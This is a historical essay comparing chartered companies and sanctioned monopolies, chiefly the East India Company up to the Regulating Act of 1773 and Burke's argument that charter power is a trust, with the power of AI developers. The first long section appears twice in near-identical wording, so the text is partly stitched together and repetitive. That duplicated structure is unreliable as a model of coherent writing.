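# Chartered Companies and State-Sanctioned Monopolies as Precedents for the Power of AI Developers

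## What chartered companies and sanctioned monopolies were

A chartered company was a business that a ruler or parliament created by a grant, called a charter, which gave it rights other traders lacked. These usually included a monopoly, meaning the exclusive right to carry on a particular trade in a particular region, and in the most extreme cases they included powers of government. European states founded dozens of such companies from the sixteenth century on, and the best known, the English East India Company, eventually ruled about a fifth of the world's population. The giant firms of the industrial age, such as Standard Oil and the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), had no armies or courts, but each controlled something a whole economy depended on, and governments had to decide whether to break the firm up, regulate it or tolerate it. A sanctioned monopoly is one that a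 government accepts and sets terms for. The companies that now train the most capable AI models have revived interest in these cases.

### Charters and why rulers granted them

Before the nineteenth century, a corporation could be created only by a specific act of the state, not by simple registration, and the state attached conditions, as Meagher recounts in *Corporate Law, Antitrust, and the History of Democratic Control*. Charters usually specified the company's permitted business and its lifespan, which was sometimes twenty years or less. They could also cap its capital and debts. The state could revoke a charter if the company abused it or left it unused, usually through quo warranto ("by what warrant"), a procedure that required the holder of a privilege to prove a right to it or lose it. Edward I had used the same procedure against his feudal lords in the 1270s.

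On paper, a chartered company had only delegated authority, meaning power granted by a higher authority. In practice, the extent of that power was less clear, and whether it could be revoked depended largely on how the charter was written. The Statute of Monopolies of 1624 stopped the English Crown from granting monopolies, except temporary ones for inventions, but it left company charters in place. Adam Smith reported in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that courts under different governments gave different answers on whether a royal charter that Parliament had never confirmed could keep rivals out of a trade. According to Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, neither Crown nor Parliament could simply take back the sovereign powers in the East India Company's charters. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in the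 Dartmouth College case of 1819 that a charter is a contract, which a state cannot rewrite alone. State legislatures responded by adding a clause to new charters that reserved the right to amend or revoke them.

Early modern rulers granted these privileges mostly because they lacked the money and officials to run forts and fleets in Asia, a one-way voyage of about five months from Europe. England had no permanent public debt until 1694, which Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, cite to show how weak royal finances were. Rulers therefore let investors pay for the ships and soldiers and repaid them with a monopoly, which cost the treasury nothing.

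Smith thought it fair to grant a temporary monopoly to merchants who open up a dangerous trade, on the same principle as an inventor's patent or an author's copyright. When the term runs out, he argued, the government should take over any forts, pay the company what they are worth and open the trade to everyone. He regarded a perpetual monopoly as an absurd tax on everybody else, who pay too much for the goods and are shut out of the business.

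Governments also granted monopolies for a less principled reason, which was to raise money quickly. In 1698 the old East India Company offered to lend the state £700,000 at 4 per cent in return for its privileges. A rival group offered £2 million at 8 per cent and won the trade. A state that borrows from a monopoly holder gains an interest in that holder's survival.

### The joint-stock company

Smith explained the joint-stock company by contrast with a partnership. A partner can leave and demand his money back, but he cannot transfer his share to a stranger without the other partners' consent, and he is liable for the firm's debts with his whole fortune. A shareholder in a joint-stock company cannot withdraw his money, but he can sell his share to anyone at the market price, and he can lose no more than his share. Directors run the business. Merchants had earlier pooled money for one voyage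 at a time, so one bad expedition could ruin them. Because a joint-stock company kept its capital, it could lose ships and sail again the next year.

Pooled capital also helped trading companies become governing powers. The regulated company, an older form, was more like a guild, in which each member paid an entrance fee and traded on his own account under common rules. Smith repeated the merchant Josiah Child's observation that regulated companies had never kept forts or garrisons abroad, while joint-stock companies frequently had. A regulated company had no common fund to build them with, and its directors had private businesses of their own and could even gain if the general trade shrank. The directors of a joint-stock company had both the money to build forts and a motive to do so. Smith added that companies with the right to keep forts had constantly made war and peace as well.

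Historians use the term "company-state" for a chartered company that also governed. According to Phillips and Sharman, such companies could found colonies, try civil and criminal cases, mint coins, collect taxes, fight on land and sea, and make war and peace with non-European rulers. This is quasi-sovereign power, meaning power of a kind that states normally hold, in private hands. It seemed less strange then than it does now, because towns, guilds and crusading orders had exercised powers of government for centuries. The philosopher Jean Bodin insisted in 1576 that sovereignty cannot be shared, but Srivastava reads this as a proposed remedy for the disorder around him rather than a description of how Europe worked.

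Smith thought these companies were bad at what they did. He argued that "negligence and profusion" must prevail because directors manage other people's money, and he cited a French economist's list of fifty-five joint-stock companies for foreign trade that had all failed despite their monopolies. Smith thought the list had two or three errors and several omissions. Phillips and Sharman say that the big company-states beat most of their competitors for most of two centuries. I don't think the two verdicts really contradict each other.

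## What chartered companies and sanctioned monopolies were

A chartered company was a business that a ruler or parliament created by granting it a charter, which gave it rights other traders lacked. These usually included a monopoly, the exclusive right to carry on a particular trade in a particular region, and the most powerful companies also received powers of government. European states founded dozens of chartered companies from the sixteenth century on, and the best known, the English East India Company, eventually ruled about a fifth of the world's population. The giant firms of the industrial age, such as Standard Oil and the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), had no armies or courts, but each controlled something a whole economy depended on. Governments had to decide whether to break these firms up, regulate them or tolerate them. A monopoly that a government accepts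 and sets terms for is a sanctioned monopoly. The rise of the companies that train the most capable AI models has revived interest in these cases.

### Charters and why rulers granted them

Before the nineteenth century, only an act of the state could create a corporation, and the state attached conditions, as Meagher recounts in *Corporate Law, Antitrust, and the History of Democratic Control*. Charters tended to name the business the company could carry on and generally fixed its lifespan, sometimes at two decades or less. They might also cap its capital and debts. The state could revoke a charter if the company abused it or left it unused. The usual procedure was quo warranto ("by what warrant"), which required the holder of a privilege to prove a right to it or lose it. Edward I had used the procedure against his feudal lords in the 1270s.

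Formally, a chartered company held only the authority that a higher authority had delegated to it, but in practice the limits of that grant were less clear. The Statute of Monopolies of 1624 stopped the English Crown from granting monopolies, except temporary ones for inventions, but it left company charters standing. Courts under different governments disagreed on whether a royal charter that Parliament had never confirmed could keep rivals out of a trade, as Adam Smith reported in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Neither Crown nor Parliament could simply take back the sovereign powers in the East India Company's charters, according to Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in the Dartmouth College case of 1819 that a charter is a contract, which a state cannot rewrite alone.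 State legislatures responded by reserving, in new charters, the right to amend or revoke them, so how easily a grant could be revoked depended largely on how it was drafted.

Early modern rulers granted these charters mostly because they lacked the money and officials to run distant forts and fleets themselves. A one-way voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months. England had no permanent public debt until 1694, which Phillips and Sharman (2020) cite in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* as evidence of how weak royal finances were. Rulers therefore let investors pay for the ships and soldiers, and repaid them at no cost to the treasury by granting them a monopoly.

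Smith thought this was a fair bargain if it was temporary. He argued that merchants who open up a dangerous trade could be granted a monopoly on the same grounds as an inventor's patent or an author's copyright. When the term runs out, he thought, the government should take over any forts it needs, pay the company what they are worth and open the trade to everyone. He regarded a perpetual monopoly as an absurd tax on everybody else, who pay too much for the goods and may not enter the business.

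Governments also granted monopolies for a less principled reason, to raise money quickly. In 1698 the old East India Company offered to lend the state £700,000 at 4 per cent in return for its privileges. A rival group offered £2 million at 8 per cent and won the trade. A state that borrows from a monopoly holder then has an interest in keeping it in business.

### The joint-stock company

Smith explained the joint-stock company by contrasting it with a partnership. A partner can demand his money back, but he cannot transfer his place to a stranger without the others' consent, and he is liable for the firm's debts with his whole fortune. A shareholder in a joint-stock company cannot withdraw his money, but he can sell his share to anyone at the market price, and he can lose no more than that share. Directors run the business. Merchants had earlier pooled money for one voyage at a time, so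 a single bad expedition could ruin them. Because a joint-stock company kept its capital when shareholders left, it could lose ships and still sail again the next year.

Pooling capital in a joint stock also helped traders become governors. The older regulated company was more like a guild, in which each member paid an entrance fee and traded on his own account under common rules. Smith repeated the merchant Josiah Child's observation that regulated companies had never kept forts or garrisons abroad, while joint-stock companies frequently had. A regulated company had no common fund to build forts with, and its directors, who had private businesses, could even gain if the general trade shrank. The directors of a joint-stock company had both the money to build forts and a reason to do so. Smith added that companies with the right to keep forts had constantly made war and peace as well.

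Historians use the term "company-state" for a chartered company that also governed. According to Phillips and Sharman, such companies could found colonies, try civil and criminal cases, mint coins, collect taxes, fight on land and sea, and make war and peace with non-European rulers. These powers are called quasi-sovereign because a private company held powers that normally belong to states. This seemed less strange then than it does now, because towns, guilds and crusading orders had long exercised similar powers. The philosopher Jean Bodin insisted in 1576 that sovereignty cannot be shared, but Srivastava treats this as a remedy Bodin was prescribing for the disorder around him, not an accurate description of how Europe worked.

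Smith thought these companies performed badly. He argued that "negligence and profusion" must prevail because directors manage other people's money. He cited a French economist's list of fifty-five joint-stock companies for foreign trade that had all failed despite their monopolies, though he thought the list had two or three errors and several omissions. But Phillips and Sharman credit the big company-states with outcompeting most of their rivals until the late eighteenth century. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Smith was comparing the companies with private merchants in an open trade, while Phillips and Sharman compare them with the alternatives in a trade that required armed force. One alternative was the Portuguese crown's own enterprise in Asia, where officials on three-year terms pocketed the revenue while the king paid for defence.

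### Three routes to exceptional power

A private firm can gain unusual power through a grant from the state, control of a market, or the state's dependence on the firm.

In the market case, "monopoly" has the economist's sense of a position strong enough that a firm can restrict output and hold its price above cost, even though no law reserves the trade to it. Meagher calls these monopolies constructed rather than self-generating, because the state's rules on companies and property help to build them. One example is the American business trust. Charters generally barred companies from owning stock in one another, so in the 1880s industrialists handed the shares of many companies to a single board of trustees, who ran them as one. The common law did little to stop this, because judges could refuse to enforce an agreement in restraint of trade only when a private party brought the case. The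 Sherman Act of 1890 let the federal government sue. The law that grew from it, which prohibits monopolization and agreements that restrain competition, is still called antitrust after the trusts.

Dependence arises when a government cannot do something important without the firm, such as service its debts or fuel its navy. Unlike the others, dependence requires neither a charter nor control of a market.

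Of the five cases, the Hudson's Bay Company, which held the fur country of northern Canada under a charter of 1670, is the clearest example of a grant. The East India Company also began with a grant and ended up supporting British public finances. Standard Oil came to dominate American oil refining through the market. The Bell System (AT&T with its local telephone companies, its manufacturer Western Electric and Bell Laboratories) started from patents, grew by controlling its market, and then accepted regulation in return for keeping its dominance. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company had a concession from the Persian government, but its influence in London came from the Royal Navy's need for oil.

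### Relational and structural power

Dependence is easy to miss if power means one party forcing another to do something. Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, called that relational power and distinguished it from structural power, which comes from control over security, production, credit or knowledge. Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure* quotes her 1988 definition of structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done". A supplier uses relational power when it threatens to cut off a ministry, but it has structural power when every ministry has to plan around its prices, standards and delivery dates, even if it never threatens anybody.

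Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, apply the idea to the rocket company SpaceX, which they compare with the East India companies. SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit rose from under 10 per cent in 2014 to nearly 80 per cent in 2025. When President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, its chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the capsule that takes American crews to the International Space Station. Both threats were relational, but Musk's was backed by structural power because the United States had no ready substitute. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that governments let this happen because of rivalry with other countries. A state competing with China does not want to slow down its own leading firm, so it leaves the firm alone and becomes more dependent on it. This is forbearance, a government's choice not to restrain a firm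 because it depends on the firm or fears helping a rival country.

The argument is persuasive on why governments hesitate but weaker on what the firm can then do. Strange's 1988 book attacked the idea that America was in decline, and it counted the structural power of the US government together with that of the corporations dependent on it. Marcuzzi and Terzi need to separate the two, which is closer to her later book, *The Retreat of the State* (1996). Whether a firm can turn its position against its own government has to be shown case by case. A better technology could also topple the leader, but Marcuzzi and Terzi put SpaceX about ten years ahead, long enough in their view for its practices to become rules. The leading share of Europe's trade with Asia did pass from the Portuguese to the Dutch to the English, but the peaks came more than a century apart, in the 1570s, the 1710s and the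 1820s.

### What firms took over, and what states did about it

Firms this far apart in time are hard to compare directly. It helps to ask which functions of government each one performed:

- Force: soldiers, warships and forts, or the means of using them.
- Taxation: payments people cannot refuse, as distinct from prices.
- Law and courts: rules that bind outsiders, with judges and punishments.
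- Money: minting coin or issuing currency.
- Diplomacy: treaties, alliances, war and peace.
- Control of an essential service: something the public or the state cannot do without.

The East India Company gained its powers over 165 years. It was granted the power to make laws in 1600, to keep its own forces and make peace in 1661, and to coin money in 1677. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, rather than any English authority, gave it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal. Supplying an essential service differs from the other items on the list because most firms that do it never govern anyone. It is included because industrial monopolies come closest to the power of a state when they supply such a service.

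States have answered in seven main ways:

- Conditional renewal: the grant expires, and the state demands concessions for extending it.
- Supervision: officials named by the state direct or oversee the firm's decisions.
- Price regulation: one firm may dominate, but the state controls its prices and duties of service, which makes it a regulated monopoly.
- Breakup: the state splits the firm, by judgment or by consent decree, a court order that settles a government lawsuit on terms both sides accept.
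- Shareholding: the state buys part of the firm.
- Purchase: the state pays for the firm's powers or property, as Smith proposed for the forts.
- Takeover: the state assumes the powers by statute, as Britain did in India in 1858.

Shareholding, purchase and takeover are all forms of absorption. Renewal is not always available as a tool, because it requires a charter that expires. During the nineteenth century, Britain and the American states began to let anyone form a company by registering it, so a modern company has no charter to renew. Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest government contracts as a substitute, since a large customer can also set conditions.

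They also cite the French and Portuguese crowns, which held shares in their East India ventures, as precedents for a public minority stake. Phillips and Sharman's account makes that an awkward precedent. French kings promised investors control of the management, security of capital and the right to sell their shares, and broke every promise. The shares were so unattractive that nobles could pay off fines by buying them. Heavy royal control probably did more harm than the shareholding itself (the French king had put up only a fifth of the capital), but a state that owns part of a firm may go on to take more of it.

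The response lag is the time between a firm acquiring a power and the state effectively limiting it. Marcuzzi and Terzi conclude from the English, Dutch and Hudson's Bay companies that states tended to step in only when the consequences of inaction had become politically hard to ignore. This conclusion rests on only three companies, all of which grew large enough to be famous.

### What a comparison has to show

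Writers in history, law and machine learning now compare AI developers with chartered companies or sovereign powers. The historian William Dalrymple, in *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* (2026), compares technology and AI firms with the East India Company. The lawyer Simon Chesterman uses the language of sovereignty in the title of *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025). *The Invisible Charter* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, likens the leading AI laboratories to the Company as it moved from trade to government. Such resemblances are easy to find. To count as evidence, a comparison has to show the same mechanism at work in both cases, for instance that dependence produced forbearance and forbearance produced more dependence, and to account for the cases that turned out otherwise.

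Many chartered monopolies never became company-states. The Turkey Company had exclusive rights and even helped to pay for an ambassador, but it never ruled any territory. The Danish East India Company, founded in 1616, had too little capital and lacked the treaty-making authority of its English and Dutch rivals, and it soon depended almost entirely on its king. France faced the same competitors on the same ocean and didn't produce a company-state either. Monopoly, distance and rivalry were therefore not enough to create one. Phillips and Sharman argue that private investors stayed away from the French and Danish companies because their kings would not give up control, while the English and Dutch companies flourished as long as their governments were too weak to send armies and officials across the world themselves. Once those governments could do so, they no longer needed the companies.

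## How the East India Company came to govern Bengal, 1600 to 1773

When Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600, it had no territory or soldiers. Its 216 founding members, headed by the Earl of Cumberland, received a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Strait of Magellan. They could also make "reasonable" laws for their employees and punish offenders with fines or prison. Ilbert (1922) points out in *The Government of India* that this was no more than a corporation's ordinary power to make by-laws.

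The Company's authority grew in small steps. Fines and prison could not control a crew on a long voyage, so the Company regularly asked the king for commissions that let its commanders punish murder and mutiny. In 1615 James I allowed the Company to issue these commissions itself. In 1623 he extended them to crimes on land, with a jury for capital cases, and later grants gave the Company much broader powers.

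| Year | Instrument | What the Company gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1661 | Charter of Charles II | Warships, forts and courts; war and peace with non-Christian rulers |
| Late 1660s | Charter of Charles II | The port and island of Bombay, for a rent of £10 a year |
| 1677 | Charter of Charles II | A mint at Bombay, for coins current in Asia but not in England |
| 1683 | Charter of Charles II | An army raised in Asia, and martial law |
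| 1687 | Permission from James II | The right to charter a town government at Madras |
| 1758 | Charter of George II | Plunder taken by its own forces; the right to give up conquered land by treaty |
| 1765 | Grant of the Mughal emperor Shah Alam | The taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa |

The Crown gave away less than the list suggests. In 1683 Charles II kept sovereignty over the Company's forts and the right to make war and peace himself whenever he chose to intervene. The monopoly was even less secure. Elizabeth could end it on two years' notice if the trade did not profit the realm, and her successors on three. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2017) shows that the early Stuart kings rarely gave notice before infringing it. James I licensed a rival trader in 1604, Charles I took stock in another venture, and in 1641 Charles made the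 Company hand over pepper worth £63,283 on credit. The Company never recovered about half of the money. Srivastava's point that nobody could simply take back the Company's sovereign powers therefore needs qualifying. A king could end the monopoly or take the Company's goods, but he had no officials in Asia to take over the forts.

In 1687 the king's ministers discussed whether the Madras charter should carry the royal seal or the Company's. The Company's governor persuaded them to use the Company's by warning that men with royal commissions would become too haughty for the Company to control.

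The Company also needed permission to trade from the Mughal emperors, who ruled most of India. According to Srivastava, the directors told their agents to obtain this permission in the name of the Company only, not the English nation. The Company therefore got its powers from two rulers and could cite the authority of one against the other.

### From the king to Parliament

The charter came to court in *East India Company v. Sandys*, which lasted from 1683 to 1685. Thomas Sandys was an interloper, a trader without a licence from the Company, and the Company had the Admiralty stop his ship in the Thames. His lawyers argued that the charter was void because it created a monopoly, and that its powers made the Company "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The Company replied that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts and diplomacy that made trade with Asia possible.

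In *The Argument of the Lord Chief Justice*, Jeffreys upheld the charter on the ground that the king alone controls foreign trade, as he controls war and peace. The Company's rights therefore depended on the king's authority to grant them. But Jeffreys also cited the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius for the idea that long possession "will in time give a right".

The victory lasted less than ten years. The Revolution of 1688 removed James II, who was the Company's patron, and strengthened the Company's rivals in Parliament. The Company then carelessly missed a payment of a new tax on joint-stock companies and forfeited its charter. Josiah Child, who dominated the Company, obtained a new charter in October 1693 through what Ilbert calls "profuse bribes". Bogart reports that when the Commons investigated in the spring of 1695, the Company was alleged to have spent more than £200,000 on the king and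 members of Parliament (MPs). Popular accounts often date the scandal to 1693, the year of the charter, and Dalrymple dated it to 1697 in an interview with Indian Link.

The money bought very little. In January 1694, after the Company had again held a ship in the Thames, the Commons resolved that every English subject could trade to the East Indies unless an Act of Parliament prohibited it. From then on the Company needed votes in Parliament as well as support at court. In 1698 a rival group outbid it for the trade, and the two companies merged in 1709.

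### Plassey and the diwani

By the late 1720s Bengal supplied 70 per cent of the Company's trade. The province belonged to the Mughal Empire, but the empire was breaking up, and Bengal's governor, the nawab, ruled more or less independently. In 1756 the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June.

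Clive owed the victory more to treachery than to firepower. Thomas Gidney, reviewing Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) for the LSE, stresses that the nawab's general Mir Jafar betrayed the nawab in a plot instigated by the Jagat Seths, a family of Bengali bankers. Mir Jafar became the new nawab. Clive took £2.5 million from the Bengal treasury for the Company and £160,000 for himself, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament’s “Fateful Decision” of 1767* (2019).

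Neither the Crown nor Parliament had authorized the conquest of Bengal in advance. The charter of 1758 covered plunder that the Company had already taken. It also let the Company dispose of land conquered from Indian rulers without the king's consent, which was required only for land taken from European powers.

After the Company won another victory, at Buxar in 1764, Clive obtained the diwani from Shah Alam in August 1765. The two chief officials of a Mughal province were the diwan, who collected the revenue and ran the civil courts, and the nazim, who commanded the troops and dealt with crime. The Company became diwan, but Indian officials went on collecting the taxes until 1772. The nawab remained nazim in name, although the Company now controlled the army and the money. Clive wanted to keep a nawab because other Europeans might refuse to pay revenue to a Company that openly ruled. Srivastava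 puts the population that the Company now taxed at 10 million, twice that of England, while Clive later told Parliament it was 20 million.

Ilbert thought the result resembled a protectorate. When English law was an obstacle, the Company could act as the emperor's agent, and at other times it could rely on its charter. The grant also gave the Company the revenue while leaving someone else responsible for law and order.

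### Claiming a right to rule

Srivastava cites an older view, from the historians C. A. Bayly and H. V. Bowen, that the Company became a sovereign by accident and against its will. She tested this view against the minutes of all 16,740 meetings held between 1678 and 1795 by the Company's directors, who met three times a week, and its shareholders, who met every quarter. The British Library had only recently allowed researchers to photograph these records.

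She counted a discussion of sovereignty each time the subject was an agenda item. She did not rely on the word "sovereign", which had no settled use at the time, because the directors usually expressed claims to sovereignty as "rights". Her published yearly count covers 1750 to 1775. It rises around agreements with the French in 1753 and 1765 and with the Dutch in 1761, stays high after the Company received the diwani, and peaks in 1773, when Parliament passed the Regulating Act.

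She bases her main finding on the Company's wording. In 1698 the directors petitioned Parliament to protect their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". When they opposed Lord North's bill in the early 1770s, they defended only their "rights". In 1769 Clive told the Commons that the Company were sovereigns of a country larger than France and Spain together, without mentioning a grant from anyone. She concludes that the Company had gone from claiming a privilege delegated by others to claiming a right of its own. She attributes this change to war, because each peace negotiation forced the Company to state what it owned and on what authority.

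The count supports only part of this. It shows when sovereignty was being discussed, but finding out what the directors claimed requires interpreting particular documents. The peak in 1773 is also ambiguous, because any company will talk about its rights when Parliament is about to take some of them away. And because the series starts in 1750, it cannot show that such talk was rarer before Plassey.

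The documents are also mixed on whether the Company saw itself as an independent sovereign or as a holder of property under English law. As early as the 1680s the directors held that English sovereignty stopped at the borders of England and Wales. In the 1690s an anonymous defender of the Company, quoted by Bogart, compared its monopoly to a landed estate, and so already claimed it as a right. In 1783 the directors were again complaining about the loss of their "rights and privileges". Even in the fight over North's bill they appealed to the law of the land and the public faith of the nation, as an English property owner would and an independent sovereign would hardly need to.

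The accident theory is still the weaker explanation, because the Company had wanted territory long before its employees got the chance to take Bengal. In 1689, almost seventy years before Plassey, the directors resolved that revenue "must make us a nation in India". In 1765 Clive wrote, "We must indeed become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name". The directors did not choose the place or the date. A letter and its reply took ten months, long enough for men in India to start a war and settle the peace before London could object.

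### Money and votes at Westminster

Bogart counts four to nine current or former Company directors in the Commons at any time between 1722 and 1747. The Company also lent the government money whenever its monopoly came up for renewal or a war became expensive, including £1 million in 1744. The pressure to lend then eased for a while because the government had learned to borrow cheaply from the public, and it demanded no loan during the Seven Years' War (1756–63).

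Bengal gave Company officials a new kind of influence in Britain. Two or three hundred of them came home between the 1760s and the 1780s, and some of the richest, an unpopular group whom the English called nabobs, bought estates and seats in Parliament.

Dalrymple's 2026 article popularised two figures for this influence. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that about one in 20 MPs sat on the Company's board and about 40 per cent held its shares. The first figure cannot be right for any single moment, because one in 20 of the Commons' 558 members is 28, and the Company had only 24 directors. The second is well above the figure in his earlier book, *The Anarchy*, where he wrote that nearly a quarter of the MPs who voted to leave the Company's conquests in its hands owned its stock.

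Bogart's figures, from parliamentary lists and Company records, show that 57 members represented the Company's interest in 1784, about a tenth of the House. This is compatible with 40 per cent of members owning shares, because a shareholder didn't have to vote as the Company wished. But Bogart's count is the better measure of political strength, and a tenth of the House was enough to matter. By 1790 the number had reached 69, half of whom supported the government, and losing their support could have threatened a prime minister's hold on office.

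Shareholders also disagreed among themselves. News of the diwani set off a wave of speculation, and *People* (Bowen, 2009) describes how speculators and rival factions quickly changed who owned the Company in the 1760s. The shareholders forced the dividend up from 6 per cent to 10 per cent in 1766 and 12½ per cent in 1767, over the objections of the directors, who knew about the debts.

The government also wanted a share. Its leader, William Pitt the Elder, by then Lord Chatham, held that the new territory legally belonged to the Crown. Edmund Burke, then a supporter of the Company, saw this as an attack on chartered rights. Most politicians had little basis for deciding, because Parliament had paid hardly any attention to India before the 1760s (Bowen, 2009, *The policy-makers*).

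Under a settlement in 1767, the Company kept the territory and its revenues and agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year. Parliament also temporarily capped the dividend at 10 per cent, and in 1769 it extended the agreement for five years. According to Bogart's tables, total government revenue in 1770 was about £11.2 million, so the payment equalled 3.6 per cent of it, and customs duties on the Company's trade brought in another 7.5 per cent. Parliament had left open who owned Bengal, and the Treasury now had a direct interest in how much the Company could collect there.

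### Famine and bankruptcy

The Company's employees were rich, but the Company was not, although ministers had assumed it was. A Commons committee later counted about £5.9 million in presents that princes and others in Bengal had given to employees between 1757 and 1766, not including the grant to Clive after Plassey. The Company owed more than £6 million. It supported an army of about 30,000 men and paid roughly £1 million a year to the emperor, the nawab and other Indian notables. In 1769 Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore, defeated its forces in the south and dictated the terms of peace.

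In 1770 famine struck Bengal. Ilbert repeats an old estimate that it killed more than a third of the inhabitants. The figures are rough, but a population of 10 to 20 million would put the deaths at about three to seven million. Indian rulers had commonly given tax relief in a famine, but according to Gidney's account for the LSE, the Company kept collecting taxes to support its share price.

The directors went on declaring dividends of 12 and 12½ per cent, but the Company's money was in Bengal, far from its creditors in London. Employees who wanted to send their fortunes home paid rupees into the Company's treasury in India and received bills that the Company had to honour in Britain. Dutch smugglers had meanwhile taken much of its American tea market. When a banking panic hit London in June 1772, the Company could no longer borrow enough to meet its obligations. In July the directors found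 that it would be £1,293,000 short over the next three months, and in August they told Lord North, the prime minister, that only a public loan of at least £1 million could save it. Bogart mainly blames the cost of war in India, but also the new payments to the government.

The Act that Ilbert cites lent the Company £1.4 million at 4 per cent. Bogart gives the same sum, though Srivastava gives £1.5 million when she describes North's proposal. Until the Company repaid the loan in 1777, Parliament limited its dividends to 6 per cent and suspended the £400,000 payment. Parliament also demanded accounts every six months and restricted the bills from India to £300,000 a year. (The UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* says the Company paid £40,000 every two years to keep its territory, which doesn't fit these terms.) In 1773 the government also gave the Company better terms for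 selling tea in America, which led to the Boston Tea Party.

### The Regulating Act of 1773

North used the loan to change how the Company governed. The directors at first said they would rather go without the money. They fought hardest over appointments, because letters took so long that whoever held office in Calcutta would in practice decide on war and peace. They lost, and the Regulating Act passed by a huge majority.

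Parliament put Bengal under a governor-general and a council of four, and named all five people in the Act. The first governor-general was Warren Hastings, already the Company's governor there. Only the king could remove any of the five during their five-year terms, and only if the directors asked him to. The Company's other two main governments, at Madras and Bombay, now needed consent from the governor-general and council at Calcutta to start a war or sign a treaty, except in emergencies or on direct orders from the Company. The directors had to send the British government copies of reports from Calcutta on revenue, civil and military affairs within fourteen days of receiving them. The Crown also gained a supreme court at Calcutta and chose its judges.

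To curb corruption, other provisions barred officials from accepting presents from Indian rulers and tax collectors from trading on their own account. The governor-general received £25,000 a year, a salary meant to be high enough that he would not need corrupt income. In London, a shareholder now needed £1,000 of stock to vote, up from £500, and had to have held it for a year, which made it harder for speculators to buy control.

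Parliament made no binding decision on the largest question, which was whether the Company's territory belonged to the state. In May 1773 the Commons resolved that territory won by force or treaty did belong to the state, but it also cleared Clive, and North left the principle out of the Act. He argued that the Crown would govern the territory better than the directors did, but he did not take it from them. He also left the trade monopoly in place. Srivastava, following the historian Nick Robins, says he did so because the monopoly was the main channel through which Indian revenue reached Britain. The Company would regain the right to choose the governor-general and council after five years.

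The new government worked badly. Hastings, the governor-general, had one vote on the council and needed a majority. Of the four other members, only Richard Barwell came from the Company's service. The other three arrived from England and outvoted Hastings until 1776. Ilbert's account of the council members doesn't support Srivastava's claim that the Company held a majority. The Act also failed to settle whether the council or the court had final authority, what law the court should apply, or which Indians it could try. Parliament had to amend it in 1781 and replaced much of it in 1784.

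Ilbert concluded from these years that when a chartered company governs on a large scale, the state soon has to accept financial responsibility for it and then takes control. The Company asked for a loan seven years after it gained the diwani of Bengal. One case is weak evidence for a general rule. In this case, it took the prospect of bankruptcy in London, two years after the famine, to make Parliament change how Bengal was governed.

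## Burke's argument that chartered power is a trust, and the trial of Warren Hastings

The Regulating Act did not keep the East India Company out of war or debt. By 1783 it had fought the Marathas and Mysore at the same time and faced about £4 million in bills of exchange drawn on it from India. That November Charles James Fox, who shared power with Lord North in a new coalition government, introduced two bills on India. The main one would have handed the Company's territories, revenues and trade to seven commissioners, whom Parliament would appoint for four years. The other laid down rules for officials in India.

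Opponents called the plan an attack on chartered rights. Edmund Burke had made the same complaint about Chatham's plans in 1767, but he had since spent nearly three years on a Commons committee investigating Bengal and had helped write Fox's bill. He answered the objection in a speech he published in 1784 as *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the 1st December 1783*.

### The argument from trust

Burke began with the word "charter", which the English revered because of Magna Carta. He said that Magna Carta restrained power and destroyed monopoly, while the Company's charter created power and established monopoly. He argued that nobody has a natural right to rule other people or to shut them out of a trade, so it was misleading to call such privileges "the chartered rights of men". In his view, they at best suspended everyone else's natural rights.

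Burke granted that the Company had bought its rights from the king and Parliament, honestly and several times over, and he did not conclude that they were void. These rights included the power to exclude other British subjects from trade with half the globe, collect £7 million a year in territorial revenue, command 60,000 soldiers, and dispose of the lives and fortunes of thirty million people.

In return, Burke asked his opponents to accept that people are naturally equal, so all political power over them, and every privilege that excludes them, is artificial and takes something from them. Whoever holds such power or privilege must therefore use it ultimately for the benefit of those people. Burke called power held on these terms a trust, meaning a duty owed to others (different from the business trusts of the 1880s). He concluded that the holder must account for the power, and that it ends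 "when it substantially varies from the purposes" that made it lawful.

Burke argued that the Company had to answer to Parliament because its power came from Parliament. Selling that power made no difference, because Parliament had sold "our authority, not our control" and had no right to sell its duties. If anything, having taken the money made it more urgent for Parliament to intervene. Proof of abuse would break the contract and allow Parliament to take the power back. Burke considered Parliament's own authority a trust too, and said that its use of the recovered power would show whether it had been right to recover it.

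### Four conditions for revoking a charter

Burke said he would not strike off "an atom" of the charter unless he could plainly see four things:

- The abuse affects something important.
- The abuse is great.
- It is habitual, not accidental.
- The body that commits it cannot be cured as it stands.

The importance of the Company's dominions was the easiest point for Burke to prove. He put their area at 281,412 square miles, larger than any European state except Russia and Turkey. He thought their population of thirty million was more than four times Great Britain's, although modern estimates of Britain's population make it closer to three times. He also compared the territory with the German Empire, province by province, to help members of Parliament imagine Indian princes and bankers as like people they knew.

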